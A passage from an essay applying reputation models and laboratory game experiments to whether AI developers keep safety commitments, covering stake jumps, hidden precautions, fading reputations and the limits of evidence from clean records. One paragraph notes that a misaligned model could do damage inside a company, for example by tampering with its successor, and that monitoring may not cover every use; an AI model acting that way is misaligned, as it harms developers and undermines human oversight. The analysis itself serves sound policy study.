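In the trust game the two thresholds are the same. An opportunist who acts safely gives up 1 now. One more chance to break trust is worth 2 in the next stage, or 2δ today, and an endless run of safe stages is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Either makes up for that loss if δ is at least 1/2. More generally, if a breach always brings *g* more than the payoff of 1 from safe conduct, the threshold is *g*/(1 + *g*), which rises to 3/4 if *g* is 3. Below the threshold no opportunist imitates, and the audience should trust only a developer whose reputation is already at least *q*.

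A developer's δ includes the probability that it will still be in business, so competition can lower it. Suppose a developer would value the next stage at 0.95 if it were sure to survive, but thinks it has an even chance of surviving a race with its rivals. Its δ is then 0.475, just below the threshold, so it has no reason to imitate. The race that Jacob Coxon complained of at Anthropic could lower δ for any type of developer. A committed developer would still take the safe action, but it might not survive to be trusted again.

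Growth has the opposite effect. If every payoff grows by 20% from one stage to the next, a δ of 0.9 is equivalent to a δ of 1.08 without growth. A fast-growing company therefore has a strong reason to protect its reputation, and that reason weakens if its growth slows.

### A jump in the stakes

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies a person who must decide whether to rely on someone who may be a friend or an enemy, and who can show they are reliable only by how they behave. An enemy therefore has a reason to give accurate information for a long time. They lie when lying would gain them more than they could still gain by being believed, and afterwards nobody believes them. Sobel uses the same reasoning to explain why long partnerships can work without binding contracts.

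Successful imitation can increase the gain from abandoning it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may have learned an opponent's secrets and wants to look ignorant. While the spy does nothing, the opponent acts more openly on its own information. This makes the secrets more valuable to the spy, who eventually uses them and so no longer looks ignorant. An AI developer's customers might likewise give it more of their business each year that nothing goes wrong, which would increase what it could gain from breaking its safety commitments.

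The trust game shows how large the jump has to be. The stake *s* is the extra payoff from a breach in a given stage, and it equals 1 in an ordinary stage. In this example, a developer with a reputation of 10% faces one unusual stage followed by ten ordinary ones.

If an opportunist acts safely in the unusual stage and keeps its 10% reputation, it gets 1 in that stage and 8 over the ten ordinary stages (1 in each of the first six and a total of 2 from the last four). If it breaks trust, it gets 1 + *s* in the unusual stage and nothing afterwards. So it is certain to act safely as long as *s* is below 8.

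If *s* is a little above 8, an opportunist gains by imitating only if that improves its reputation. Some opportunists therefore break trust, which raises the reputation of the remaining developers to 12.5%. An opportunist with that reputation can keep imitating until three ordinary stages are left, when it again needs a reputation of 12.5% to be eligible for trust. It earns 1 in each of seven stages and then 2 if the audience still trusts it. If the audience trusts with probability *t* at that point, the ten stages are worth 7 + 2*t*, which can be anything from 8 to 9. If *s* is 8.5, for instance, *t* has to be 0.75.

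When the stake is above 9, the reputation of the developers that act safely would have to rise to at least 25%. By Bayes' rule, at most 10/25 of all developers can then act safely. This is below the trust threshold of one half, so an audience that knows the stake refuses to trust them.

| Stake *s* in the unusual stage | Opportunists who would act safely | All developers who would act safely | Audience that knows the stake |
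|---|---|---|---|
| below 8 | 100% | 100% | trusts |
| 8 to 9 | 78% | 80% | trusts |
| 9 to 10 | 33% | 40% | refuses |
| 10 to 11 | 11% | 20% | refuses |
| above 11 | 0% | 10% | refuses |

A refusal does little harm to either side. The audience withholds trust for one stage and learns nothing, so the developer's reputation stays at 10% and the audience then trusts it again.

The result is worse if only the developer knows the stake. The audience thinks the stage is an ordinary one, in which it expects every developer to act safely, so it trusts. Acting safely doesn't improve the developer's reputation, because the audience doesn't know that it has seen a test. The ten later stages are therefore worth exactly 8, and every opportunist breaks trust if *s* is above 8. At a stake of 8.5, all opportunists break trust, compared with 22% if the audience knows the stake.

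An impatient imitator will breach for a smaller stake. With ten ordinary stages to come, the largest stake at which a breach is deterred falls from 8 to about 5.2 if δ is 0.9 and to about 3.4 if δ is 0.8. Adding stages can't fully make up for this, because if δ is 0.9, even an endless series of ordinary stages deters only breaches with a stake of 9 or less.

The audience can therefore learn little from a long clean record about how a developer will act when the stake is much larger. An opportunist with a limit of 8 will pass a hundred tests with a stake of 5, just as a committed developer will, and then fail the first one with a stake of 10. The audience can protect itself only if it sees the larger stake coming and can withdraw its trust.

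A more harmful breach also raises the trust threshold *q*. If the audience loses *L* from a breach and gains 1 from safe conduct, *q* is *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 99% for a loss of 99 and 99.9% for a loss of 999. If every stage carries such a loss, the audience should trust a developer with a reputation of 10% only if at least 230 stages remain when *L* is 99, or 2,302 when *L* is 999.

The audience's loss need not be proportional to the developer's gain. Skipping a test might save a developer only a few weeks and still expose the public to a disaster. In the model, trust is safe even then if the developer's stake is small and known, because every opportunist prefers to run the test. But this conclusion depends on the audience being nearly certain of the stake. If there is a one in ten chance that the next stage has a hidden stake above 8, safe conduct is 91% likely, and trust is a mistake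 once the audience's possible loss is more than about ten times its gain. If the possible loss is 1,000 times the gain, a one in 900 chance of a hidden stake is enough to make trust a mistake.

### A reputation not yet worth protecting

Imitation can break down because the reputation is worth too little, as well as because the stake is too high. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989) shows that the reputation's value can be too low at the start as well as at the end.

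In Diamond's model, borrowers take out a new loan in every period. Some have only a safe project, some have only a risky one that loses money on average, and some can choose between the two. Lenders can see whether a borrower repays but not which project it picks. They never lend again to a borrower that has defaulted, because a default proves that the project wasn't safe. Borrowers that keep repaying pay less and less interest, since those with only risky projects gradually drop out.

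In an invented example, the safe project turns 1 into 1.20, while the risky one turns it into 1.80 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.90. Lenders need to get back 1 on average. A borrower who owes 1 keeps 0.20 for certain with the safe project, and 0.80 half the time with the risky one, an average of 0.40. A borrower with only one loan therefore chooses the risky project, because the lender bears the loss if it fails.

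Now suppose there are 30 loans, δ is 0.7, a quarter of the borrowers have only the risky project, and hardly any have a choice. Lenders charge 14% on the first loan, 8% on the second, 4% on the third, and less and less after that. Working backwards from the last loan gives the plan of a borrower who can choose:

| Loan | Project | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | risky | interest is high, so the borrower's record is worth little |
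| 3 to 27 | safe | a clean record gives access to cheap loans |
| 28 to 30 | risky | too few loans remain |

Only one in four such borrowers gets through the first two loans without defaulting, and lenders then treat these borrowers as good risks, although they were lucky. If δ were below 2/3, a clean record would never be worth protecting, and the borrower would gamble on every loan until it defaulted.

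Diamond's borrower can behave badly at first and well later, because a gamble that succeeds looks like caution. This isn't possible for an opportunist in the trust game, where the audience sees the first breach. A developer is in the borrower's position if outsiders see its accidents but not its precautions. A newcomer with little reputation might then take risks that an established rival would avoid, and might start to act carefully only once it has a good record to protect.

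A developer's reason to be careful can also depend on what other developers do. *Fragility of reputation and clustering of risk-taking* (Ordoñez, 2013) models many borrowing firms. Lenders see which firms survive and how many firms with the same reputation default. If lenders believe that most firms with a choice are playing safe, they credit a firm's survival partly to good conduct. If they believe that all these firms are gambling, they attribute survival to luck, and a careful firm gains no reputation by surviving. Over a range of economic conditions, either widespread caution or widespread gambling can sustain itself.

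Ordoñez then assumes that each firm has its own slightly inaccurate information about those conditions. This leaves a single tipping point for each level of reputation, and a small change near it can make similar firms start taking risks at the same time. Firms with middling reputations are cautious because survival would improve their standing a lot, and firms with good reputations are cautious because they have a valuable future to lose. Both groups give up caution under similar conditions. If customers and regulators came to believe that every AI developer was skipping the same precaution, an accident-free year would earn none of them much credit, and each would have less reason to take the precaution.

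Easier finance can also undermine the discipline. Asano (2016), in *Reputation acquisition in imperfect financial markets*, extends Diamond's model and finds that the discipline collapses as borrowers become able to pledge more of their returns to lenders and as interest rates fall over time.

### Escape from punishment

Losing the audience's trust is a weaker threat if customers can't leave. In the earlier example of an unusual stage followed by ten ordinary ones, suppose the developer still gets 0.5 in each stage when the audience no longer wants to trust it, because its customers have built their systems around its models.

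An opportunist that acts safely in the unusual stage can expect a total of 10.5: 1 in that stage, 1 in each of the next six, 2 from a breach when four stages are left, and 0.5 in each of the last three. If it breaks trust at once, it gets 1 + *s* in that stage and 0.5 in each of the ten later stages, a total of 6 + *s*. The stake at which it breaks trust has therefore fallen from 8 to 4.5. If it could keep 0.9 per stage after a breach instead of 0.5, that stake would be 1.7, not far above the stake in an ordinary stage.

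In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study an extreme version of this problem between states. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage (a lasting ability to get its way against every rival). They doubt such an advantage is technically possible, but think fear of one could lead other states to attack first.

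They call the central difficulty the power-shift problem. A promise has to hold in a future where the state that made it is far more powerful, and its conduct today may be weak evidence of how it will act then. A penalty that looks large now may also look trivial later. Suppose the penalty for breaking the promise is 10. That is enough to deter a state that would gain 6 by exploiting its rivals. If AI raises that gain to 100, the state can break its promise, accept the penalty and still come out 90 ahead.

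In Patell and Guest's formal model, a state that expects to gain an advantage is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival must decide whether to start a preventive war before the advantage arrives. An aggressive state wants to avoid that war at least as much as a restrained one does, so in the basic version it makes the same promise of restraint and waits. The rival can't tell the two types apart from the promise alone. Both types keep the promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage.

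Ordinary reputational penalties are too weak to offset a gain of that size. States usually hold each other to account because they will have to deal with each other again, but a dominant state may no longer need the others. Patell and Guest think it would still lose something by breaking its promise, since ruling as a tyrant may be worse than growing rich among willing partners, but probably not enough to make the promise credible. They also consider placing valuable assets with a third party, to be forfeited after a breach. An aggressive state could wait to break its promise until it had got the assets back, and if it never got them back, it might be able to take them by force.

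A company seems much less likely than a state to escape punishment completely. A state with a decisive advantage has no authority above it, but a company is subject to courts, regulators and a government with police and an army, so it would need a much larger lead to put itself beyond punishment. It also depends on others for chips, electricity and data centres, and they can stop supplying it.

A partial escape is more plausible, because a company's audience includes several groups, and each can lose its influence over the company at a different time. Customers may find it too costly to switch. Investors can't get back money that the company has already spent. Resignations will matter less if AI models can do the departing employees' work. Regulators may hesitate to punish a company whose systems the government relies on. These changes don't require world domination, and the calculation above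 shows that a partial escape is enough to lower the limit considerably.

Companies may also become less independent of states. Patell and Guest point out that the US government could buy strategic capabilities from independent companies or become more closely involved in running them. If that happened, a company's promise would hold only if the government also showed restraint. The government has already awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million.

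The power-shift problem is weaker if the lead is uncertain or temporary. Patell and Guest note that a rival who expects to catch up needs reassurance only until then. A developer that expects competitors to catch up within a year or two still has a reason to keep its customers' trust, because it will need that trust again. In the power-shift problem, the developer's preferences stay the same while its power grows. Preferences can also change, which Patell and Guest treat as a separate type-shift problem.

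### What would count as the end for an AI developer?

In these models, a last stage is any point after which the developer no longer gains from being trusted. The company may continue operating for decades afterward.

| Event | What the developer or its owners no longer need | What still restrains them |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive capability lead | customers' goodwill, if there is no comparable product | the law, suppliers and the chance that rivals catch up |
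| Sale of the company | future trust, for owners who take cash and leave | the buyer, who pays less for a damaged name |
| Stock market listing | the approval of investors who have already bought new shares | later fundraising, customers, and staff who hold shares |
| Insolvency | almost any future trust in the company | managers' and employees' own careers |

A listing is the weakest of these. Anthropic kept the money from its November 2026 offering whatever happened to its share price, so it no longer has to win over those buyers. But a listed company usually raises more capital later, and a scandal would reduce the wealth of the founders and employees who own its shares. A listing may matter more by changing who makes decisions and how much weight they give to the next few quarters, which would mean a lower δ in the model.

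Insolvency comes closest to a true last stage. Diamond assumes that a borrower can never end up with less than zero, as limited liability broadly ensures for a company's shareholders. Owners who are about to lose everything lose little more if a gamble fails, and they gain if it succeeds. A developer running out of money therefore has the strongest reason to ship a model early, and its reputation has the least effect on that decision.

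A sale or capability lead that everyone can see coming would affect conduct before it happens. If the audience knew that trust would stop mattering on a certain date, the whole final phase would come before that date, so there would be reason to worry even before the last day leading up to a takeover.

Even when every payoff is known, an opportunist in the final phase breaks trust only with some probability, so the models give the odds of a breach at a given stage but can't predict its date. Kreps and Wilson get a similar result in their second model, where both sides have private information and the entrant may be a strong type that gains by entering even if it has to fight. A weak incumbent and a weak entrant can then keep hurting each other for a long time, each hoping that the other will give in. One of them is certain to give in eventually, but the chance in any one round is small.

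Outsiders also don't know a real developer's δ, its stakes or the number of stages it expects. Ordoñez finds that firms can abandon caution without any obvious change in economic conditions. The models do predict an order of events, with long imitation first and breaches bunched near the end. Experimenters can test this order in laboratory games such as the centipede, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop.

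## Do people in experiments imitate and defect as the model predicts?

The laboratory game closest to the trust game is about loans. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had one borrower face a series of eight lenders. Each lender sees what happened in the earlier periods and decides whether to make a loan, and a borrower who gets one repays it or defaults. Most borrowers earn more by defaulting. The experimenters pay the rest to prefer repaying, which makes them the committed type. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, list the payoffs, in a currency that the subjects later exchanged for dollars:

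| | Lender | Ordinary borrower | Committed borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, repaid | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan, default | −100 | 150 | 0 |

A default costs the lender much more than a repayment earns, so lending is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or 79%. In three sessions the experimenters announced that 33% of borrowers were committed. Kreps and Wilson's method then gives the odds that an ordinary borrower, the opportunist of this game, should default on a loan:

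| Period | Prior of 33% | Prior of 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 35% | 15% |
| 6 | 42% | 42% |
| 7 | 56% | 56% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

After much practice, the subjects came close to this pattern. Camerer, Ho and Chong report that lenders learned to lend in the early periods and rarely lent in periods 7 and 8. Ordinary borrowers rarely defaulted early but usually defaulted if they got a loan in the last two periods. They kept repaying for longer, and repaid more often, than the model predicts. Some lenders also lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, which no lender in the model would do.

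### The prior people bring with them

Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment by supposing that lenders came to the laboratory already suspecting that some ordinary borrowers would repay anyway. They called this suspicion a homemade prior, and a value of 17% fitted best. It raises a 33% prior to 44%, which delays the first defaults from period 4 to period 5 (last column of the table).

The figure was also about 17% in three sessions where only 10% of borrowers were committed. The experimenters then ran sessions with no committed borrowers. The model predicts no lending in that case, but people lent and borrowers repaid, and a homemade prior of about 17% fitted the results again.

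That consistency was partly luck. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, points out that Camerer and Weigelt had estimated the homemade prior from only one period of each game, the first with many defaults. Schmidt used all the periods and got 7% when the announced share of committed borrowers was 33%, 19% when it was 10% and 20% when it was zero. Combining these with the announced shares gives lenders a total prior of about 38%, 27% and 20%. Lenders therefore responded to the announced share, but their total prior changed by much less than the share did.

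Brandts and Figueras (1997), in *An Exploration of Reputation Formation in Experimental Games*, also varied the number of rounds and the probability behind the players' uncertainty. Both matter for an AI developer, since nobody announces either. If people outside the laboratory resemble these lenders, an opportunistic developer starts with some trust it did nothing to earn, even if its audience has been told there are no committed developers.

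Schmidt also tested whether the reputation model was needed. In the sessions with no committed borrowers, the model without a homemade prior fitted the data worse than tossing a coin for every decision. With a homemade prior, it fitted much better than a model in which everybody sticks to fixed odds whatever has happened. So the subjects were responding to each other's records, though the size of the prior differed between groups of subjects.

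Lenders may not be thinking about types. In Camerer, Ho and Chong's model, lenders learn from experience whether lending pays, while most borrowers plan ahead and "teach" them to lend by repaying. The model predicted 76% of choices in games it had not been fitted to, compared with 72% for a version of the reputation equilibrium that allows for mistakes. It also predicted the jump in defaults in periods 7 and 8, which the equilibrium model missed. To fit the data, the equilibrium model needed a homemade prior of 91%, which Camerer, Ho and Chong call absurdly high.

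An opportunistic developer could exploit an audience that learns in this way more easily than one that, like Kreps and Wilson's, works out what an opportunist would do next.

### What happens when cheating pays less

The model makes the odd prediction that, in the final phase, the borrower's probability of repaying depends on the lender's payoffs and the lender's probability of lending depends on the borrower's. This is because each side's probability has to leave the other side indifferent between its options. With the payoffs above, repaying costs an ordinary borrower 90 now, and getting another loan is worth up to 140 more than being refused one. Lenders should therefore lend with probability 90/140, or 64%.

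Suppose a default brought the borrower 100 instead of 150. Repaying would then earn 40 less than defaulting, and another loan would be worth 90 more than a refusal. The model predicts that lenders would lend only 44% of the time, and that borrowers would default as often as before even though they had less to gain from it.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, tested this. They first ran the lending game with Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs and got similar results, although their game had six periods and the borrower faced the same lender throughout. They then reduced the ordinary borrower's payoff from defaulting. Contrary to the theory, borrowers changed their behaviour and lenders did not lend less. Ochs and Neral found that no homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could reconcile these results with the theory. Schmidt still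 fitted one to their data and got 6% with the original payoffs and 30% with the reduced one, although lenders had no obvious reason to think better of the borrowers.

An online atlas of replications lists this experiment as a failed replication of Kreps and Wilson. That seems too harsh, because the broad pattern did reappear when the payoffs were the same. The failure is in how behaviour shifts when the payoffs change, which matters for policy. Suppose a fine in the trust game from the earlier sections cuts the opportunist's extra payoff from a breach from 1 to 0.5. The model predicts that, in the final phase, the audience will trust the developer a third of the time instead of half, and opportunists will breach as often as without the fine. The laboratory results give little reason to believe this, and a fine probably does make late breaches rarer.

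### Price wars in the laboratory

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game, in which one monopolist, either weak or strong in Kreps and Wilson's sense, meets eight potential entrants in turn. Weak monopolists very often fought the early entrants, as the model predicts. They did so even when the experimenters had included no strong monopolists, contrary to Selten's argument that the chain never fights. But several of the model's detailed predictions failed, and according to Schmidt, allowing for homemade priors would not fix them.

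Experiments with less stylized markets have given mixed results. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) review one group of experiments that found no predatory pricing even in very favourable conditions. Harrison found it in a design with several markets. Goeree and Gomez could not reproduce that result with the same design, but found predatory pricing in a simpler one. People may need to understand the game before they start to build a reputation in it. An AI company's managers have to recognize for themselves that a release decision also affects the company's reputation.

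It also seems to matter whether a reputation builder faces the same opponent throughout. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* compares a single opponent who stays for the whole game with a series of opponents who each play once, in both chain-store and buyer–seller games. In theory the difference should have no effect, but in the laboratory the opponents who stayed challenged the reputation builder significantly more often. Reputation builders were more predictable than the equilibrium requires, so a test revealed more about what they would do next, and only opponents who stayed could later use what their own tests had revealed. A regulator or a large customer would have the same reason to test a developer, but a one-time buyer would not.

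### A pile of money that keeps growing

In the lending game, the stakes are the same in every period. The centipede game is the closest test of what happens when stakes rise. Two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player can take the larger part of a pile of money, which ends the game, or pass, which makes the pile grow. In the four-move version in McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), the pile doubles with each pass. If both players always pass, the first mover gets $6.40 and the other gets $1.60.

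A selfish player takes at the last move, because $3.20 is better than $1.60, so by Selten's reasoning the first player should take 40 cents at once and end the game. But Caltech's magazine reports that only one of the 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity, and nine passed even at the fourth move.

| Move | Taker gets | Other player gets | Takes predicted with 5% altruists | Takes observed |
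|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | 0% | 7% |
| 2 | $0.80 | $0.20 | 65% | 38% |
| 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | 86% | 65% |
| 4 | $3.20 | $0.80 | 86% | 75% |

The last two columns give the share of players who took the money among those who reached that move. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results with a model in which some players are altruists who always pass, and they estimated that share at about 5%. Selfish players then have a reason to pass early on to look like altruists.

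The predictions in the table come from a simple version of this idea in which nobody makes mistakes. Passing at move 3 means giving up $1.60 for $6.40 if the other player passes and $0.80 if they don't, which is worthwhile if they will pass with a probability of at least 1/7. The same minimum applies at each earlier move. An altruist share of 1/7 would be enough to keep the game going at move 3, and 1/49 would be enough at move 1. With 5% altruists, which is between the two, every first mover passes. At move 2, just enough selfish players pass that a player who has passed has a 1/7 chance of being an altruist.

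The basic model gets the direction right but predicts that people will take the money earlier than they do. McKelvey and Palfrey's full model fits better because it also allows for mistakes and for players who disagree about how common altruists are.

A six-move version of the experiment started with the same amounts. Of the players who reached each move, 1% took the money at the first, 7% at the second, 21% at the third, 53% at the fourth, 73% at the fifth and 85% at the last. At the third move the taker gets $1.60 in both versions, but 65% took it when one more move remained and only 21% when three did. Players seem to have cared more about what they could still gain by waiting than about the size of the prize. This fits the comparison an opportunist makes in the trust game.

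Altruism can't be the whole explanation. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, kept the total payoff fixed, so passing could not make the two players better off together. Subjects still often failed to stop where the theory predicts. According to EconPort, an online handbook of experimental economics, the main rival explanation is error, because some players try out strategies and some press the wrong key.

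The game is also an imperfect model of a developer and its audience. Either player can take the money, while in the trust game only the developer can break trust and the audience can only stay away. Every prize is also bigger than the last, so the game can't show how people react to a sudden jump in stakes that only one side can see.

### From students to companies

These subjects were mostly playing for small sums, and they might behave differently with more at stake. When McKelvey and Palfrey made the four-move payoffs four times larger in one session, the shares who took at each move were 15%, 44%, 67% and 69%. People took slightly more often at the start than they did with the smaller payoffs, but the pattern was the same. This is weak evidence about a decision worth billions of dollars, and an experiment with stakes that large isn't possible.

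The subjects' practice is a more serious problem. Camerer and Weigelt's subjects played the whole eight-period game roughly 70 to 100 times in a session, and the analysis left out the first third because people were still learning. Schmidt confirmed that the model fits worst in those early games. In the sessions with 33% committed borrowers, the fitted model treated 30% of choices as random in the first third and 12% in the last. Lenders learned to stop lending in periods 7 and 8 largely by seeing what happened in those periods in earlier games. An AI developer's customers have never watched a developer reach the end of its horizon, so a defection may catch them out more easily than it would practised subjects. The developer has no practice either, and might misjudge when its reputation has stopped being worth protecting.

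Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) compared many experiments on the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Subjects came to cooperate until a certain round, as long as the other player did, and to cheat from then on. How much they cooperated at first depended on the payoffs. But with all the payoffs and game lengths tested, subjects moved towards cheating earlier as they gained experience, as backward induction implies. The laboratory evidence for late defection is therefore quite broad, and it does not depend on experimenters planting committed players.

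Unlike companies, subjects in these games also know which round is the last. In theory, if every round has the same chance of being the last, people should cooperate as much in round ten as in round one. But *Facing the Grim Truth* reports that subjects who played against robots cooperated less as the rounds went by, perhaps because they were trying to cheat in what they guessed was the final round. An opportunistic developer could likewise guess wrongly that a takeover or a decisive lead is coming, and break trust too early.

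Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) reviewed the centipede experiments since 1992 and found that players cooperate often except in extreme conditions. Payoffs had the most influence on how often they cooperated, but it also mattered whether individuals or groups were deciding. Many people contribute to a company's decisions, so experiments on individual students may not predict how a board of directors would behave.

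People in experiments seem to treat conduct and promises differently. Bracht and Feltovich, in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, ran a trust game in which an investor decides whether to hand money to someone who can keep all the returns. In some versions the investor could see how that person had behaved before, and in others the person could send the investor a message at no cost. Seeing past behaviour increased cooperation a great deal, while messages had very little effect.

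## Which precautions does an imitator take, and which does it skip?

In the lending experiments, every lender could see whether the borrower had repaid earlier loans. An AI developer's audience sees much less. It can read the company's safety policy but can't watch the engineers who are supposed to follow it. An opportunist earns a reputation only from what its audience can observe, so it has no reputational reason to take a precaution that outsiders can't check.

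### Visible work and hidden work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. A teacher paid by test scores, for instance, will spend less time on whatever the tests leave out. For an AI developer, the reward is the audience's trust.

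Suppose an opportunistic developer has ten safety engineers to divide between writing up safety tests for publication and securing its own systems. On either job, the first engineer prevents losses of 10 to the company, the second prevents 9, and so on, down to 1 for the tenth. If the audience ignores the publications, the company puts five engineers on each job and prevents losses of 80. If each engineer on publications also earns trust worth 4 to the company, it moves two engineers from security to publications, and the losses it prevents fall to 76. If that trust is worth 10 per engineer, all ten work on publications and the losses prevented fall to 55.

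If being trusted allows the company to hire two more engineers, however, then at a reward of 4 it puts eight on publications and four on security. Together they prevent losses of 86, more than at the start, even though security has one engineer fewer. Rewarding visible precautions can therefore make a developer safer overall, provided the reward pays for enough additional work.

The table sorts a developer's main precautions by how much outsiders can check.

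| Precaution | What outsiders can check | Why an opportunist might take it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | the text and any changes to it | customers and regulators read it |
| System card (a report on a new model's tests) | the results the developer chooses to report | buyers expect one |
| Delayed release | the date, but often not the reason | a faulty product would annoy customers |
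| Security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | almost nothing until a theft becomes public | a thief would be taking its main product |
| Care in using its own unreleased models | almost nothing | a mistake could damage its own systems |
| Care in testing | the published account of the tests | customers notice some faults |
| Staff time spent on safety | figures the company gives out, and public resignations | recruits may ask about it |

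The last column shows that an opportunist won't skip every hidden precaution. It will protect its model weights from a rival who wants to copy them, because a theft would cost it money. But it will spend less on this than the public would want, since it doesn't bear the harm that a thief could do to others with the model. The precautions it is most likely to skip are those that are hard to see and mainly benefit other people.

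Competition for staff works in a similar way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This pressure can improve a whole industry, but only on practices that candidates can hear about before joining.

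Outsiders have a much harder time following how a company uses its own models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A misaligned model might do damage inside the company long before then, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

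Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that places no binding limits on internal use. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. A committed developer might want flexibility too, so the gap is weak evidence of whether the company is committed or imitating. But an imitator would leave a gap in its limits on internal use, because a breach there would be the hardest to notice.

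Even a published report may reveal little about the care that went into it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, which was poor evidence about the level of risk because its sample was small and its questions were loose. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, none of which ordinary readers had.

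### Ten clean years

Hidden carelessness should show up eventually as accidents. But serious accidents are rare even at careless companies, so their absence reveals little.

Suppose a serious incident has a yearly chance of 1% at an opportunistic developer and 0.1% at a committed one. The chance of ten clean years is then 90.4% for the opportunist and 99.0% for the committed developer. If the audience starts with a reputation of 50%, Bayes' rule gives:

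P(committed | ten clean years) = (0.5 × 0.990) / (0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.904) ≈ 52%

Raising the reputation from 50% to 90% would take about 243 years without a serious incident. A single serious incident in the first year would cut it to 9%.

Smaller incidents are more informative because they happen more often. If near misses are 20 times as common as serious incidents, the opportunist has a 20% chance of one each year and the committed developer has a 2% chance. Ten years without a reported near miss then raises the reputation to 88% if outsiders hear about every near miss, and to 61% if they hear about only one in four.

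The result is even worse if the two types differ in what they disclose. An opportunist that hides nine in ten of its near misses has a visible rate of 2% a year, the same as a committed developer that reports all of them. Ten clean years then leave the reputation at exactly 50%. If the opportunist hides more than that, a clean record lowers a developer's reputation.

How the audience learns about a developer also affects when the developer makes an effort. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's *Reputation for Quality* (2009), the quality of a firm's product depends on its past investments, and buyers learn about it only from occasional news. If buyers hear only bad news, such as reports of accidents, a firm has more reason to invest as its reputation improves, because it has more to lose. The new borrowers in Diamond's model are an example. If buyers hear only good news, a firm has less reason to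 invest as its reputation improves. A developer known mainly for impressive safety research might therefore make less effort once people think well of it.

### Reputations that fade

In the trust game, a single breach exposes an opportunist. If the audience sees an opportunist's conduct only imperfectly, the opportunist can skip a precaution now and then and blame any bad result on luck. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that with imperfect monitoring, a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew its type.

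Suppose a developer has a 99% reputation for testing its models thoroughly, and the audience believes that opportunists always test hastily. Outside researchers find a serious fault in 10% of models after thorough testing and in 30% after hasty testing. One such fault lowers the developer's reputation from 99% to 97%, but it would lower a reputation of 50% to 25%.

A developer that the audience trusts almost completely therefore loses very little from one bad result, so an opportunist in that position will start to cut its testing. Researchers then find faults in its models three times as often as they would if it were committed. After about 30 releases, on average, these faults bring its reputation down to 50%.

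The decline can be very slow. If opportunists cut their testing only one time in ten, and the audience knows this, faults turn up in 12% of their models instead of 10%. The reputation would then take more than 2,000 releases to fall to 50%. No AI developer will make 2,000 comparable releases, so the theorem offers little protection against an imitator that cheats rarely.

The theorem that reputations eventually fade doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine's result that a patient player can earn nearly as much as if it had committed publicly, because a patient developer can get most of the benefit of a reputation long before it fades. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the theorem to cases where the audience keeps its opinion to itself, as a large customer might, so the developer doesn't know how much trust it has left.

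The theorem does not apply to conduct that makes sense even when everyone knows the developer's type. Cabral's honest seller, who loses all future business after one broken product, can keep a good name indefinitely. An opportunist could likewise keep a lasting reputation for reliable service, which its customers check every day, while its reputation for careful internal testing gradually declined.

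### Honest developers who try to look honest

So far, wanting to look good has improved a developer's visible conduct. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model a case where it makes everyone worse off. A good mechanic wants to give each car the repair it needs, while a bad one replaces every engine. Motorists can see what the mechanic did to earlier cars but not what was wrong with them. A good mechanic who has just replaced some engines may do a cheap tune-up on a car that needs a new engine, to avoid looking like a bad one, and motorists who foresee this stop coming.

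For an AI developer, removing passages from a safety report can be the equivalent of replacing an engine. Suppose half of all reports contain details that would help an attacker, which the developer ought to cut, and the rest contain nothing dangerous. An opportunist always cuts details, whether or not they are dangerous, because they reveal its own failings. Readers can see that something is missing but not what it was. They gain 1 from a report the developer handled correctly and lose 2 from one it handled wrongly.

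A well-meaning developer that handles every report correctly is worth 1 per report to its audience, and an opportunist is worth −0.5 on average, so the audience should trust any developer with a reputation of at least 1/3. But each time a developer cuts a passage, the audience halves its odds that the developer is well-meaning. A developer with a reputation of 40% that rightly cuts a dangerous passage falls to 25% and loses the audience's trust for good, so if it cares enough about the future, it will publish the passage.

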